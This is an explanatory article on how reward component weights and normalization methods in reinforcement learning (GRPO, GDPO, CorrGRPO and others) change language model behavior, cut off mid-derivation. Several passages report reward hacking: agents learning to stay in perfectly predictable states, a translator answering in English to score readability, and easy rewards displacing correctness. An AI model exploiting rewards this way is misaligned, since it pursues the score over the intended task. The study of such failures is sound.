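# Predicting How Changes to Reward Weights and Normalization Will Change a Model's Behavior

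## Reward components, weights and normalization

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, and then to imitate example answers. Most current models next go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring program or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This rating, called the reward, usually combines several measures. For example, a developer may want answers that are correct, follow a format, stay short and seem helpful to readers. The developer scores each of these qualities separately, multiplies each score by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. Changing a weight will probably change how the finished model behaves, but it is hard to predict how, or how much, before training is done. Most of the published evidence comes from small open models, often with only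 a few billion parameters.

### How a score changes a model

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please, OpenAI briefly describes the training procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals rate each response. The model is then adjusted to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This process repeats for thousands of batches or more. OpenAI attributes the model's final behavior to the set of signals and their "relative weighting", but gives no numbers.

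Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training only shifts probability from some responses to others and doesn't add an instruction such as "be brief" to the policy, so predicting behavior means predicting which responses will become more likely.

Whether an update makes a response more likely depends on the response's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the other responses to the same prompt. A score of 0.7 is good if the others averaged 0.4 and poor if they averaged 0.9. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes the update as a product of two factors: the direction in the model's parameters that would make a response more likely, and a number for how good the response was. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one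 makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and measures each one's score against the group's average and spread. If every response in the group earns the same format score, that score cancels out, so changing its weight from 1 to 1,000 would not affect that update.

Training on reward alone can carry a model a long way from the sensible text it wrote before. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty: a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To get that divergence, take the log of the policy's probability for a response, subtract the log of the reference model's probability for it, and average over the responses the policy writes. Training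 then tries to maximize

average reward − β · KL(policy, reference model)

This problem has an exact solution, which both Lambert and Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, derive. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(reference model's probability) · exp(reward / β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.3 more than another. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the odds of the higher-scoring response relative to the other are e³, or about 20, times what they were under the reference model. Real training only approximates this optimum. Lambert reports that many recent reasoning models are trained without the KL penalty because their runs are long and their rewards are harder to exploit.

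### The weighted sum, and its units

Each separate score is a reward component, and the number that multiplies it is its reward weight. With n components the training reward is

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call this common practice for expressing priorities. Xiao and Zhu give the same formula for combining reward models, which might judge factual accuracy and completeness, for example. Published recipes include many such additions. Lambert lists a small reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers, as in DeepSeek R1 and Magistral, a reward for not switching languages partway through, and penalties on length, as in Kimi 1.5 and INTELLECT-2.

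One cannot read the weights as a list of priorities without knowing the units of the components. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters for 700 steps to control how long it thinks. Each prompt specified a target length, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the response missed its target.

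The effect of a reward weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies. Aggarwal and Welleck gave correctness a weight of 1 and subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which a response missed its target length. A response that misses by 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer. A miss of about 3,333 tokens, which was possible in this set-up, cancels that reward entirely. If they had counted length in thousands of tokens, the weight would have been 0.3 and the training would have been exactly the same.

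How much the component matters also depends on how much the responses differ on it. If the attempts at one prompt vary in length by 200 tokens, length can separate their rewards by at most 0.06, so correctness decides whenever some are right and some wrong. When all of them are right, only the length difference remains, and it determines the ranking. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards map to behavior, describes the L1 penalty as a tie-breaker among answers that correctness alone cannot rank.

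Reward components are usually on different scales, so giving each a weight of 1 does not make them equally important. Liu and colleagues trained models to call external tools with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. In experiments on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, *SAW* (2026) uses the same two rewards for one task and a quality score from 0 to 10 for another.

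### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Changing one weight changes the trade-off between reward components. In L1, a correct answer offsets a 3,333-token miss of the target length, and doubling the length penalty to 0.0006 per token cuts that to 1,667. Changing a single weight also changes the size of the total reward relative to the KL penalty. If two components each have a weight of 1, raising the first to 2 makes the ratio two to one and enlarges the total reward. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same ratio, but the reward is only a third as large. Those are different training runs, so someone asked to forecast the effect of "twice the weight on correctness" needs to know which one the developer means.

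Multiplying every reward component by the same factor doesn't change the exchange rates between them. In the exact solution above, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The policy favors the same responses more strongly and moves further from the reference model. The pair of responses whose odds shifted by a factor of 20 would now shift by a factor of about 400. Under GRPO, though, doubling the rewards doesn't change the advantage, because the algorithm divides by the group's spread, which also doubles. Doubling every weight may therefore change behavior a lot or not at all, depending on how the training code handles scale.

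Normalization rescales rewards by their average and standard deviation before the update. A developer can change it without changing any weights. In the tool-calling example, with a weight of 1 on each reward, going from the worst tool call to a perfect one gains 6 points, and fixing the format gains 1. Ordinary GRPO adds the two rewards and normalizes the sum, which divides both by the same number and keeps the six-to-one ratio. Liu and colleagues propose normalizing each component before adding them. Suppose half the responses have the right format, and half the tool calls are perfect while the rest are as bad as possible. With their method, the gap between good and bad responses is two standard deviations for each component, so the ratio becomes one to one.

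The average and spread used for normalization can be computed over different sets of responses. Liu and colleagues normalize each component within the group of responses to one prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains an image generator with three reward scores, normalizing each over the whole current batch so that no component dominates through its scale alone. Even after normalization, the effective weights may differ from the chosen ones. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that when normalized components rise and fall together, a plain sum counts their shared variation once for each component.

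A result such as "doubling the format weight improved formatting" does not transfer between projects unless they normalize rewards in the same way.

### What a forecast could claim

The weakest useful forecast about a reweighting gives only a direction, such as that raising the length penalty will bring responses closer to the target length. Aggarwal and Welleck make this kind of forecast when they write that a lower penalty favors correctness and a higher one enforces length more strictly. They kept the penalty at 0.0003, so they based the forecast on the form of the reward formula, not on a comparison of runs. It is very likely right for their case but can't be relied on in general, because Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights.

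It is harder to forecast the size of a change, such as how many tokens shorter the responses will be or how many points of accuracy the model will lose in exchange. The predicted change also has to be large enough to distinguish from noise in the evaluation. Lambert reproduces measurements by the Olmo 3 team, who ran the same evaluations repeatedly on the same trained versions of their open model. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and 0.25 on MATH, which contains competition problems. One run of each evaluation could not confirm a predicted one-point gain on GPQA, but the same gain would stand out on MATH.

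A small change in a reward weight can switch which response a model prefers. For example, suppose the L1 model has two responses available to a prompt that asks for 500 tokens: a correct one of 3,500 tokens and a wrong one of exactly 500. The wrong response scores 0. The correct one scores 1 minus 3,000 times the penalty, which is 0.1 at a penalty of 0.0003 and −0.05 at 0.00035. A model that always gave the higher-scoring response would switch abruptly from the correct response to the wrong one somewhere between those two penalties. Xu proves more generally that when several responses are tied or nearly tied for best, a tiny change in reward can make the optimal policy change abruptly.

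Xu also proves that the jump becomes a continuous change if training includes a bonus for keeping responses varied (entropy regularization), though the resulting policy is less sharply optimized. The KL penalty has a similar effect in the example. With β at 0.1, the odds of the long correct response fall gradually from 2.7 to 0.6 times their value in the reference model. These results describe ideal optima, which a run of a few hundred steps may never reach, so they are more useful for identifying a possible switch than for predicting when it will happen.

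The hardest behavior to forecast is behavior that no reward component measures, because a forecaster who knows every weight must still think to check for it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nobody intended the reward to favor mentions of creatures, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but mentions of creatures also spread to responses outside it.

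### What it costs to find out by training

Instead of forecasting the effects of a change, one can train the model and measure them. This is often sensible for a small model, but it quickly gets expensive for a large one. Lambert quotes the Olmo 3 team as saying that the theory of reinforcement learning for these models is "less developed", so they have to run multiple experiments to find good settings for each new base model. After the first release, they continued their best run, on a 32-billion-parameter model, for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which is about 113,000 GPU-hours for one setting. Testing every combination of five values for each of three weights would take 125 runs.

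Nobody does that at full scale. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs, with much of it used on smaller models. Tülu 3, another open model, took on the order of a thousand or more experiments and evaluations at 7 billion parameters. Academic groups have less compute, and Aggarwal and Welleck say they did not tune their settings extensively. A published weight may therefore be little more than a reasonable first guess that worked.

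Developers may also discover a reward's unwanted effect too late to keep it out of the next model. OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins once it had found it, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees began testing that model in Codex, the company's coding tool, it was mentioning goblins again, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to the tool's prompt to limit the mentions.

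## Working out how much each component really counts

The first step of a forecast is to calculate each component's effective weight, which is how much a response's advantage rises for one extra point on that component. The calculation uses the weights, the normalization code, and the raw scores of each response on each component, grouped by prompt. It needs no new training, because the scores are usually in the logs of an earlier run. If there is no earlier run, a developer can sample a few responses per prompt from the reference model and score those.

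### Splitting GRPO's advantage into components

If R is a response's weighted total, GRPO's advantage is

A = (R − group average of R) / σ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the totals within the group. Since R is a weighted sum, the advantage splits into one term per component:

A = Σ (w_k / σ_R) · (r_k − group average of r_k)

The effective weight of component k is therefore w_k/σ_R. Since σ_R is the same for every component, dividing by it doesn't change the ratios between their weights on that prompt.

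The tool-calling rewards from the previous section come from *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which bases correctness on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match a reference answer. Suppose both weights are 1 and the model writes four responses to a prompt.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
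| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 1.80, so GRPO gives advantages of about 1.39, −1.39, 0.28 and −0.28. (This uses ToolRL's formula, which divides by n inside the standard deviation. Code that divides by n − 1 gets advantages 13% smaller, with the same signs.) The update makes responses 1 and 3, which have the wrong format, more likely, and responses 2 and 4, which have the right format, less likely. On this prompt it therefore discourages the right format, even though format has the same positive weight as correctness.

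The variance of the total explains why. For any set of weighted components,

Var(ΣR) = ΣΣ Cov(R_k, R_l)

where the covariance measures how far two components rise and fall together, and a component's covariance with itself is its variance. Correctness has a variance of 5 here and format 0.25. Their covariance is −1, and it enters twice, which gives 5 + 0.25 − 2 = 3.25, the square of 1.80. Correctness supplies 20 times as much variance as format.

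Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, turn this into a number that anyone can compute from logs. The correlation between a weighted component and GRPO's advantage is

(σ_k² + the sum of its covariances with the other components) / (σ_k · σ_R)

In the example this comes to 0.99 for correctness and −0.83 for format. One group of four is weak evidence, but the average over a few hundred prompts is informative. If the average is close to 1 for one component and close to zero for another, training will mostly optimize the first. A component with a negative average will probably get worse, at least early in training.

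Ichihara and colleagues observed this kind of dominance in translation from English to Japanese. They trained models of about 3 billion parameters on an accuracy reward and a readability reward, and the readability reward varied more in the training curves they show. GRPO training raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model avoided difficult Japanese by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

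Each component's spread has to be measured across responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the others. Correctness then has a standard deviation of 0.5 over the whole dataset but zero within each prompt's group of responses, so it cancels out when the group mean is subtracted.

### Normalizations that change only the size of the update

Several alternatives to GRPO's division leave the balance between components on a given prompt unchanged. The simplest is to drop the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this under the name Dr. GRPO, along with removing a division by response length. The reason was that dividing by the spread biases optimization by giving extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. In the example, the advantages without division are 2.5, −2.5, 0.5 and −0.5,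 in the same proportions as before. Each component's effective weight is now its reward weight.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep a division but change what goes into it. Their starting point is a group with three components. Two of them are nearly duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98, and the third has a much larger scale. The variance of that third component alone makes up 91.1% of the variance sum, so it largely determines the size of the update, and the relationship between the other two hardly matters. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance under the square root with the corresponding correlation, which has no units:

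A = (R − group average of R) / √(ΣΣ correlation(R_k, R_l))

Each component that varies now adds exactly 1 to the sum, whatever its scale, and the correlations between components add or subtract the rest.

This stops the large component from dominating the denominator but not the numerator. In Hu and colleagues' example, the formula of Ichihara and colleagues gives the large component a correlation of about 0.98 with the advantage and each of the small ones about 0.31, under both GRPO and CorrGRPO. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, on any one prompt, the CorrGRPO advantage is the GRPO advantage times a positive constant, so the reward pushes the model in the same direction but with different strength.

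The constant can be large. In the tool-calling example, correctness and format have a correlation of −0.89, so the correlations sum to only 0.21. This increases the advantages to about 5.4, −5.4, 1.1 and −1.1, nearly four times GRPO's.

A method from robotics also aims to keep the ratios. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, estimate a separate advantage for each reward term, such as tracking a target speed or saving energy. They subtract each term's average and divide all the terms by one number, chosen so that the sum has a variance of 1. They compute this number from the whole batch, so it is also the same for every situation the robot meets. They chose not to standardize each term separately because that "would eliminate their relative scale". A later step does change the balance between terms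 by removing the parts of secondary updates that conflict with the main task.

GRPO and CorrGRPO use a different divisor for each prompt, which can change the balance between reward components over a whole batch, though not within a single prompt. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.1, and both are yes/no scores. On prompt A, half the responses are correct and all are equally brief. On prompt B, every response is wrong and half are brief. Without the division, the correct responses on prompt A would get an advantage of 0.5 and the brief responses on prompt B only 0.05. GRPO gives both an advantage of 1, and cutting the weight on brevity to 0.01 would not change the advantages on prompt B.

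*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that this can make training collapse. Wang trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to carry out multi-step tasks in a simulated household. Success earned 10 points, while a reward for predicting the next observation, with a coefficient of 0.1, could add or remove at most 0.1 points over a whole attempt. But early in training, every attempt in a group often failed, and in those groups the prediction reward could supply most of the variation. Wang proves that the coefficient then cancels out of the advantage, as long as the prediction term varies much more than the other small term, a penalty for invalid actions. Runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%, because the models had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly. Removing only the division by the spread restored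 success to the level reached without a prediction reward.

A forecaster who assumed that cutting a component's weight tenfold must weaken the component's effect would have been wrong about all three runs. The share of groups in which only the minor component varied would have been the useful warning sign.

### Normalizations that change the balance

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalizes each component within the group before adding them:

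A = Σ w_k · (r_k − group average of r_k) / σ_k

Each component's effective weight is now w_k/σ_k, where σ_k is that component's own standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.24 for correctness and 0.5 for format, so one point of correctness adds 0.45 to the advantage and one point of format adds 2. The advantages become about 0.34, −0.34, −0.55 and 0.55. Although the weights haven't changed, response 3, a mostly correct call in the wrong format, is now penalized instead of rewarded, and response 4, a poor call in the right format, is now rewarded instead of penalized. Plain GRPO would need a weight of about 4.5 on format to give the same balance on this prompt.

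GDPO then normalizes the sums over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add components. Each group's sums already average zero, so this step rescales them all by the same number and doesn't change their signs. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

The table puts the four methods side by side for the same responses. The last column concerns multiplying every weight by two.

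| Method | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Doubling all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0.28 | −0.28 | no change |
| GRPO without division (Dr. GRPO) | 2.50 | −2.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | doubles the advantages |
| CorrGRPO | 5.44 | −5.44 | 1.09 | −1.09 | doubles the advantages |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.34 | −0.34 | −0.55 | 0.55 | no change after the batch step |

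When the code normalizes each component separately, a weight has an effect only if it is applied after normalization, as in GDPO. If a developer instead writes the weight into the reward function, so that format returns 0 or 5 rather than 0 or 1, the standard deviation also grows fivefold and the weight cancels. Ichihara and colleagues, whose MO-GRPO also normalizes each component first, present this as an advantage because nobody has to tune the scales. But it also makes it easy to run an experiment on a reward weight without realizing that the weight has no effect.

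The logged scores can also be used to check a proposed weight before any training, by recomputing the advantages and counting how many change sign. In the example, if the weight on format rises from 1 to 1.5, no advantage changes sign under GRPO. Those of responses 3 and 4 would change sign at a weight of 2, and those of responses 1 and 2 at 6. Under GDPO, the advantage of response 1, the perfect tool call, turns negative at a weight of about 1.34, so a weight of 1.5 would penalize it. The calculation is exact for the first update but gradually becomes less accurate as the model's responses change.

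### How effective weights drift during training

The spread of a component changes as the model learns, so the effective weight changes even if the configuration stays the same. For a yes/no score with a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16, normalizing the component on its own gives these multipliers:

| Successes out of 16 | 1/σ | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
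|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 14 | 3.0 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 15 | 4.1 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | no signal | 0 | none |

The effective weight doubles between 8 successes and 15, then the component drops out of the update at 16. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same factor, 1/√(p(1 − p)), for GRPO with a single yes/no reward. The factor is smallest when the success rate p is one half and rises steeply as p approaches 0 or 1.

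When GRPO is applied to a summed reward, the format score's share of the total shrinks as the model learns the format, as long as the other components keep varying. The variance of the format score falls from 0.25 when 8 of 16 responses are correctly formatted to 0.06 when 15 are. Under GDPO, the format score keeps its full share until no failures remain, and a single badly formatted response gets a penalty almost four times as large as it would if half the group had failed. GDPO should therefore penalize the last few failures of an easy component more heavily than GRPO does.

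The format component stops contributing on more prompts as formatting improves. If 95% of responses have the right format and failures are independent, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no failure and give no format signal. At 99%, about 85% of groups give none.

Dividing by a small spread also magnifies scoring errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each score as a true value plus noise. When the true values are close together, the division makes differences that are mostly noise as large as real ones. With a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO's division, a lower bound on the error in a prompt's update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of its rewards. Normalizing each component separately exposes every component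 to this problem, so one with a noisy judge and a small spread could end up with a large effective weight while providing very little information.

### The tool-calling test

Liu and colleagues compared the main options on the tool-calling rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and ran each method five times. The averages on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, were:

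| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Liu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO losing information. In a group of two responses scored on two yes/no rewards, if one response satisfies neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it satisfies one reward or both. GDPO gives 0.71 for one and can give 1.41 for both. They count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and find that GDPO produces far more, and that the gap widens as the group size or the number of rewards grows.

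That count does not predict the results very well. By the paper's calculation, GRPO without division produces slightly more distinct sets than ordinary GRPO, yet it learned no formatting at all. The paper attributes this failure to instability from removing the division.

The scales of the two components suggest a simpler explanation for the format results. Correctness spans 6 points and format spans 1. The untrained model got the format right 4.74% of the time, and if that rate held on the training prompts, only about 18% of groups of four contained any difference in format. Without division, correctness differences up to six times as large could outweigh those format differences. GRPO's division gave format full-sized advantages on any prompt where the tool calls all scored the same, while GDPO did so wherever format varied. This predicts the order in the table, with no division worst,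 GRPO better and GDPO best.

It also fits the 3-billion-parameter model's results. That model already had the right format 58.37% of the time, so by the same rough calculation, format varied in about 85% of groups. GDPO and GRPO nearly tied there, at 82.23% and 81.64%.

Scale doesn't explain everything, though. Without division, the correct-format rate fell to zero, but it should have stayed near 4.74% if training had merely ignored format. Training may have reinforced correct calls in the wrong format at the expense of well-formatted ones, as in the four-response example. The covariance between the two rewards would show whether this happened. A larger effective weight on format also doesn't explain why GDPO improved accuracy. Better formatting alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the model with 0% correct format still got 29.26% of the calls right. The most useful extra run would be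 ordinary GRPO with a weight of 4 or 5 on format. If it matched GDPO, the benefit would come from the balance between the rewards, and a developer could get it by changing only the format weight.

Removing the division fixed the runs in Wang's household experiments, which seems to conflict with the tool-calling result, but the mechanism is probably the same in both. Dividing by the group's spread strengthens a small component on prompts where the large one doesn't vary. The developers wanted the model to learn the small component in the tool-calling test, whereas in Wang's test the model could exploit it.

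### CorrGRPO's results on code

Hu and colleagues tested their method on programming problems, using a weighted sum of seven rewards. The weights ranged from 0.05 for following the code format to 0.60 for passing every test. Other rewards were for similarity to a reference solution and for speed. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes on 2,641 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

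| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO has the highest average at every model size. On the 228 held-out problems from the training source, the 7B model solved many more with CorrGRPO (55) than with GDPO (37) or GRPO (36). The difference was small for the 0.5B model, which solved 9, 8 and 7 respectively. At 3B and 7B, fewer programs ran without errors under CorrGRPO than under either alternative, although this was one of the rewarded qualities.

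These gains must come from how strongly each prompt affects the update, because CorrGRPO doesn't change the balance between components within a prompt. The choice of units may also contribute. The seven weights add up to 1.5, so the standard deviation of the total can't exceed 0.75, while CorrGRPO's divisor is at least 1.7 whenever three or more components vary and none of the correlations are negative. CorrGRPO therefore probably made most of the advantages considerably smaller in this set-up. Hu and colleagues observe that its models' responses often stay varied for longer during training, and they think this helps to explain the better scores. Smaller updates could have the same effect, which could be tested by comparing CorrGRPO with GRPO at a lower learning rate.

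This dependence on units is a practical drawback for forecasters. Rescoring every component out of 100 instead of 1 leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but makes CorrGRPO's 100 times larger.

### Normalizing each component or keeping the designer's scales

The disagreement about GDPO is partly about what a reward weight means. One reading is that weights and scales together set how much each outcome is worth. Qian and colleagues chose the range from −3 to 3 empirically, and someone who adds a format point to it may intend a perfect call to be worth far more than correct formatting. On this reading, GDPO discards that decision. Another reading is that weights set how much attention each goal should get, and the scales merely reflect how somebody happened to write the scoring functions. On this reading, GRPO's plain sum is arbitrary, and normalizing each component fixes the problem.

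Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that GRPO cannot distinguish two responses with the same weighted total, whatever mix of scores produced it, and they treat this as a fault. It is a fault if the weights are rough guesses, but if the weights correctly state how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, two responses with the same total are supposed to be equally good.

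Several tasks provide evidence for normalizing each component separately. In the Japanese translation test, Ichihara and colleagues' Llama model beat the original 68.8% of the time with separate normalization, against 35.6% with GRPO and 42.6% without division. Ye and colleagues trained image-captioning models on scores for accuracy, coverage and language, and found that GDPO's normalization improved on GRPO. Those scores all run from 0 to 1, so differences in range can't fully explain the improvement, although two scores with the same range can still have very different spreads. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report about 2% higher accuracy on average with GDPO than with GRPO.

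The contrary evidence is more limited. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of training runs, describes four attempts to normalize five reward components separately for a 4-billion-parameter search agent. The components covered answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. One attempt crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory around step 213, and none matched the earlier run trained on a summed reward. Verma says this method was separate from Liu and colleagues' GDPO, although it also normalized each component within the group.

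Verma blames a diluted correctness signal and components that were too closely related. Ichihara and colleagues prove that with K equally weighted, uncorrelated components, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.45 for five. A designer who wants accuracy to dominate therefore has to give it more weight. The argument about related components is less convincing as stated. Components that rise together reinforce each other when added, and cancel only when one is a penalty, as cost is here. A more thorough search then gains reward on one component and loses it on another. The runs also differed in other ways, so this is one engineer's experience with one small model, not a controlled comparison.

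Hu and colleagues' coding results show little difference between GDPO and GRPO. The two scored within 0.2 points at three model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7B. Their formulas include each weight in its component. If their GDPO runs did the same, normalization would have cancelled the weights and given code format as much influence as passing every test, which would make the comparison unfair to GDPO.

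Normalization also doesn't prevent an easy objective from displacing a hard one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on correctness plus an easier reward such as brevity. Correctness collapsed under separately normalized rewards much as it did under a plain sum. Liu and colleagues also found that cutting the weight on a length reward often had little effect with either method.

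On balance, separate normalization is a sensible default when the scores come from judges with arbitrary scales, but a poor one when somebody has deliberately chosen how many points each component is worth. A third option may suit a developer who mainly wants predictable effects. The developer would measure each component's typical within-group spread once, on a large sample of prompts, divide the component by that fixed number, and then choose the weights. Like GDPO, this removes arbitrary units, but it also keeps the rate at which components trade off against each other fixed across prompts and throughout training. None of these experiments tested this option directly.

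### What to log

Switching methods can take a single line. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows the setting in TRL, a training library, where choosing "normalize_then_sum" turns on GDPO's method and a separate list holds the reward weights. Two runs with the same list can therefore have very different effective weights. A record that lets someone compute them later should include:

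- the raw score of every response on every component, before any weighting, with its prompt and training step;
- the weights, and whether the code applies them before or after normalization;
- the set of scores behind each average and standard deviation. Wang's code pooled up to 200 single steps from four attempts, which allows advantages of up to about 14, while a pool of four allows at most 1.5;
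- each component's standard deviation within a prompt, and the share of prompts where it is zero;
- the covariances between components, and each component's correlation with the final advantage, recomputed every few dozen steps;
- the share of prompts on which a minor component supplies most of the variation;
- for any proposed change, the share of logged responses whose advantage would change sign.

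## Predicting the shift from theory

Effective weights describe how much each reward component contributes to the next update. Theory can also describe the optimum, where training would end up if it continued until no further improvement was possible. Real runs only approximate the optimum, but for a weighted sum of rewards it obeys a few exact rules that a forecaster can apply before any training.

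### Why a component cannot fall when its weight rises

Consider first a model trained without a KL penalty. Each policy has an average score on each component, S1, S2 and so on, over the responses it writes. Its average total reward is

w1·S1 + w2·S2 + … + wn·Sn

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write a policy's value as a sum over situations and actions. Each term is the reward for taking an action in a situation, multiplied by how often the policy does so. Changing a weight changes the rewards but not these frequencies for a given policy. A graph of that policy's total reward against one weight is therefore a straight line, whose slope is the policy's average score on the component that the weight multiplies.

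The best achievable reward at each weight is the height of the highest line. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, so its slope never decreases from left to right. This slope is the winning policy's score on the component, so the score can't fall as the weight rises.

The same result follows from two inequalities. Let π be optimal at the old weights and π′ optimal after weight k rises by Δ. Under the old weights π scores at least as well as π′, and under the new weights π′ scores at least as well as π. Adding the two statements cancels everything except

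Δ · (S_k(π′) − S_k(π)) ≥ 0

This proof assumes only that each policy is the best one in the same set of available policies, so it also covers a small model that can't represent every possible policy. A KL penalty cancels along with the other terms, so the result also holds with one.

The theory guarantees much less about the other components. With two components, positive weights and no KL penalty, raising one weight can't improve the other component at the optimum. With three, raising the weight on correctness could improve helpfulness at the expense of brevity, because only the weighted sum of the other components is guaranteed not to rise.

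### Flat stretches and sudden switches

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. Answer A is thorough but long, B is short but lacks detail, and C is a compromise. In the reward, thoroughness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w.

| Answer | Thoroughness | Brevity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B wins when w is below 0.4, C wins between 0.4 and 0.6, and A wins above 0.6. Moving w from 0.41 to 0.59 doubles the ratio of the two weights but doesn't change the best answer. Moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 replaces C with A, which raises thoroughness from 0.6 to 1 and cuts brevity from 0.6 to 0. A developer who tried only 0.45 and 0.55 might conclude that the weight hardly matters.

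The weight at which a model switches answers may differ from prompt to prompt. If the switching points are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, raising w by 0.02 within that range changes the answer on a tenth of the prompts, so the average over prompts changes gradually. But some choices, such as which format to use or whether to show any reasoning, are much the same on every prompt. Their switching points may be close together, in which case the average could jump too.

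Logged responses can help locate these switches. For each prompt, a forecaster can rank the responses by total reward under the old weights and under the new ones. The share of prompts with a new top-ranked response is a rough estimate of how often the optimal answer changes. It will miss any answer the model hasn't yet produced.

### Compromises that no weighting selects

Now suppose C scores 0.4 on both components. Its total is 0.4 at every w, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5, so no choice of w makes C the best answer.

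Yet neither A nor B beats C on both components. If each prompt gets a single fixed answer, C is on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no component can improve without another getting worse. Maximizing a weighted sum can miss such points. On a graph with one component on each axis, it finds the point furthest in the direction set by the weights, which can be an outer corner of the set of outcomes but never a point in a dent between corners.

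A policy can also choose at random. One that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both components, which beats C. C is therefore not on the Pareto front for average scores, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

The half-and-half policy gives each user one of the two extreme answers. If the developer prefers a moderate answer to an even chance of either extreme, they have to change the form of the reward. Multiplying the two scores would work here, because C would score 0.16 and the other two answers would score 0.

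### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the optimum spreads probability over all the responses that the reference model could give. Its formula, stated earlier without proof, takes only a few lines to derive. For one prompt, training maximizes the policy's average of

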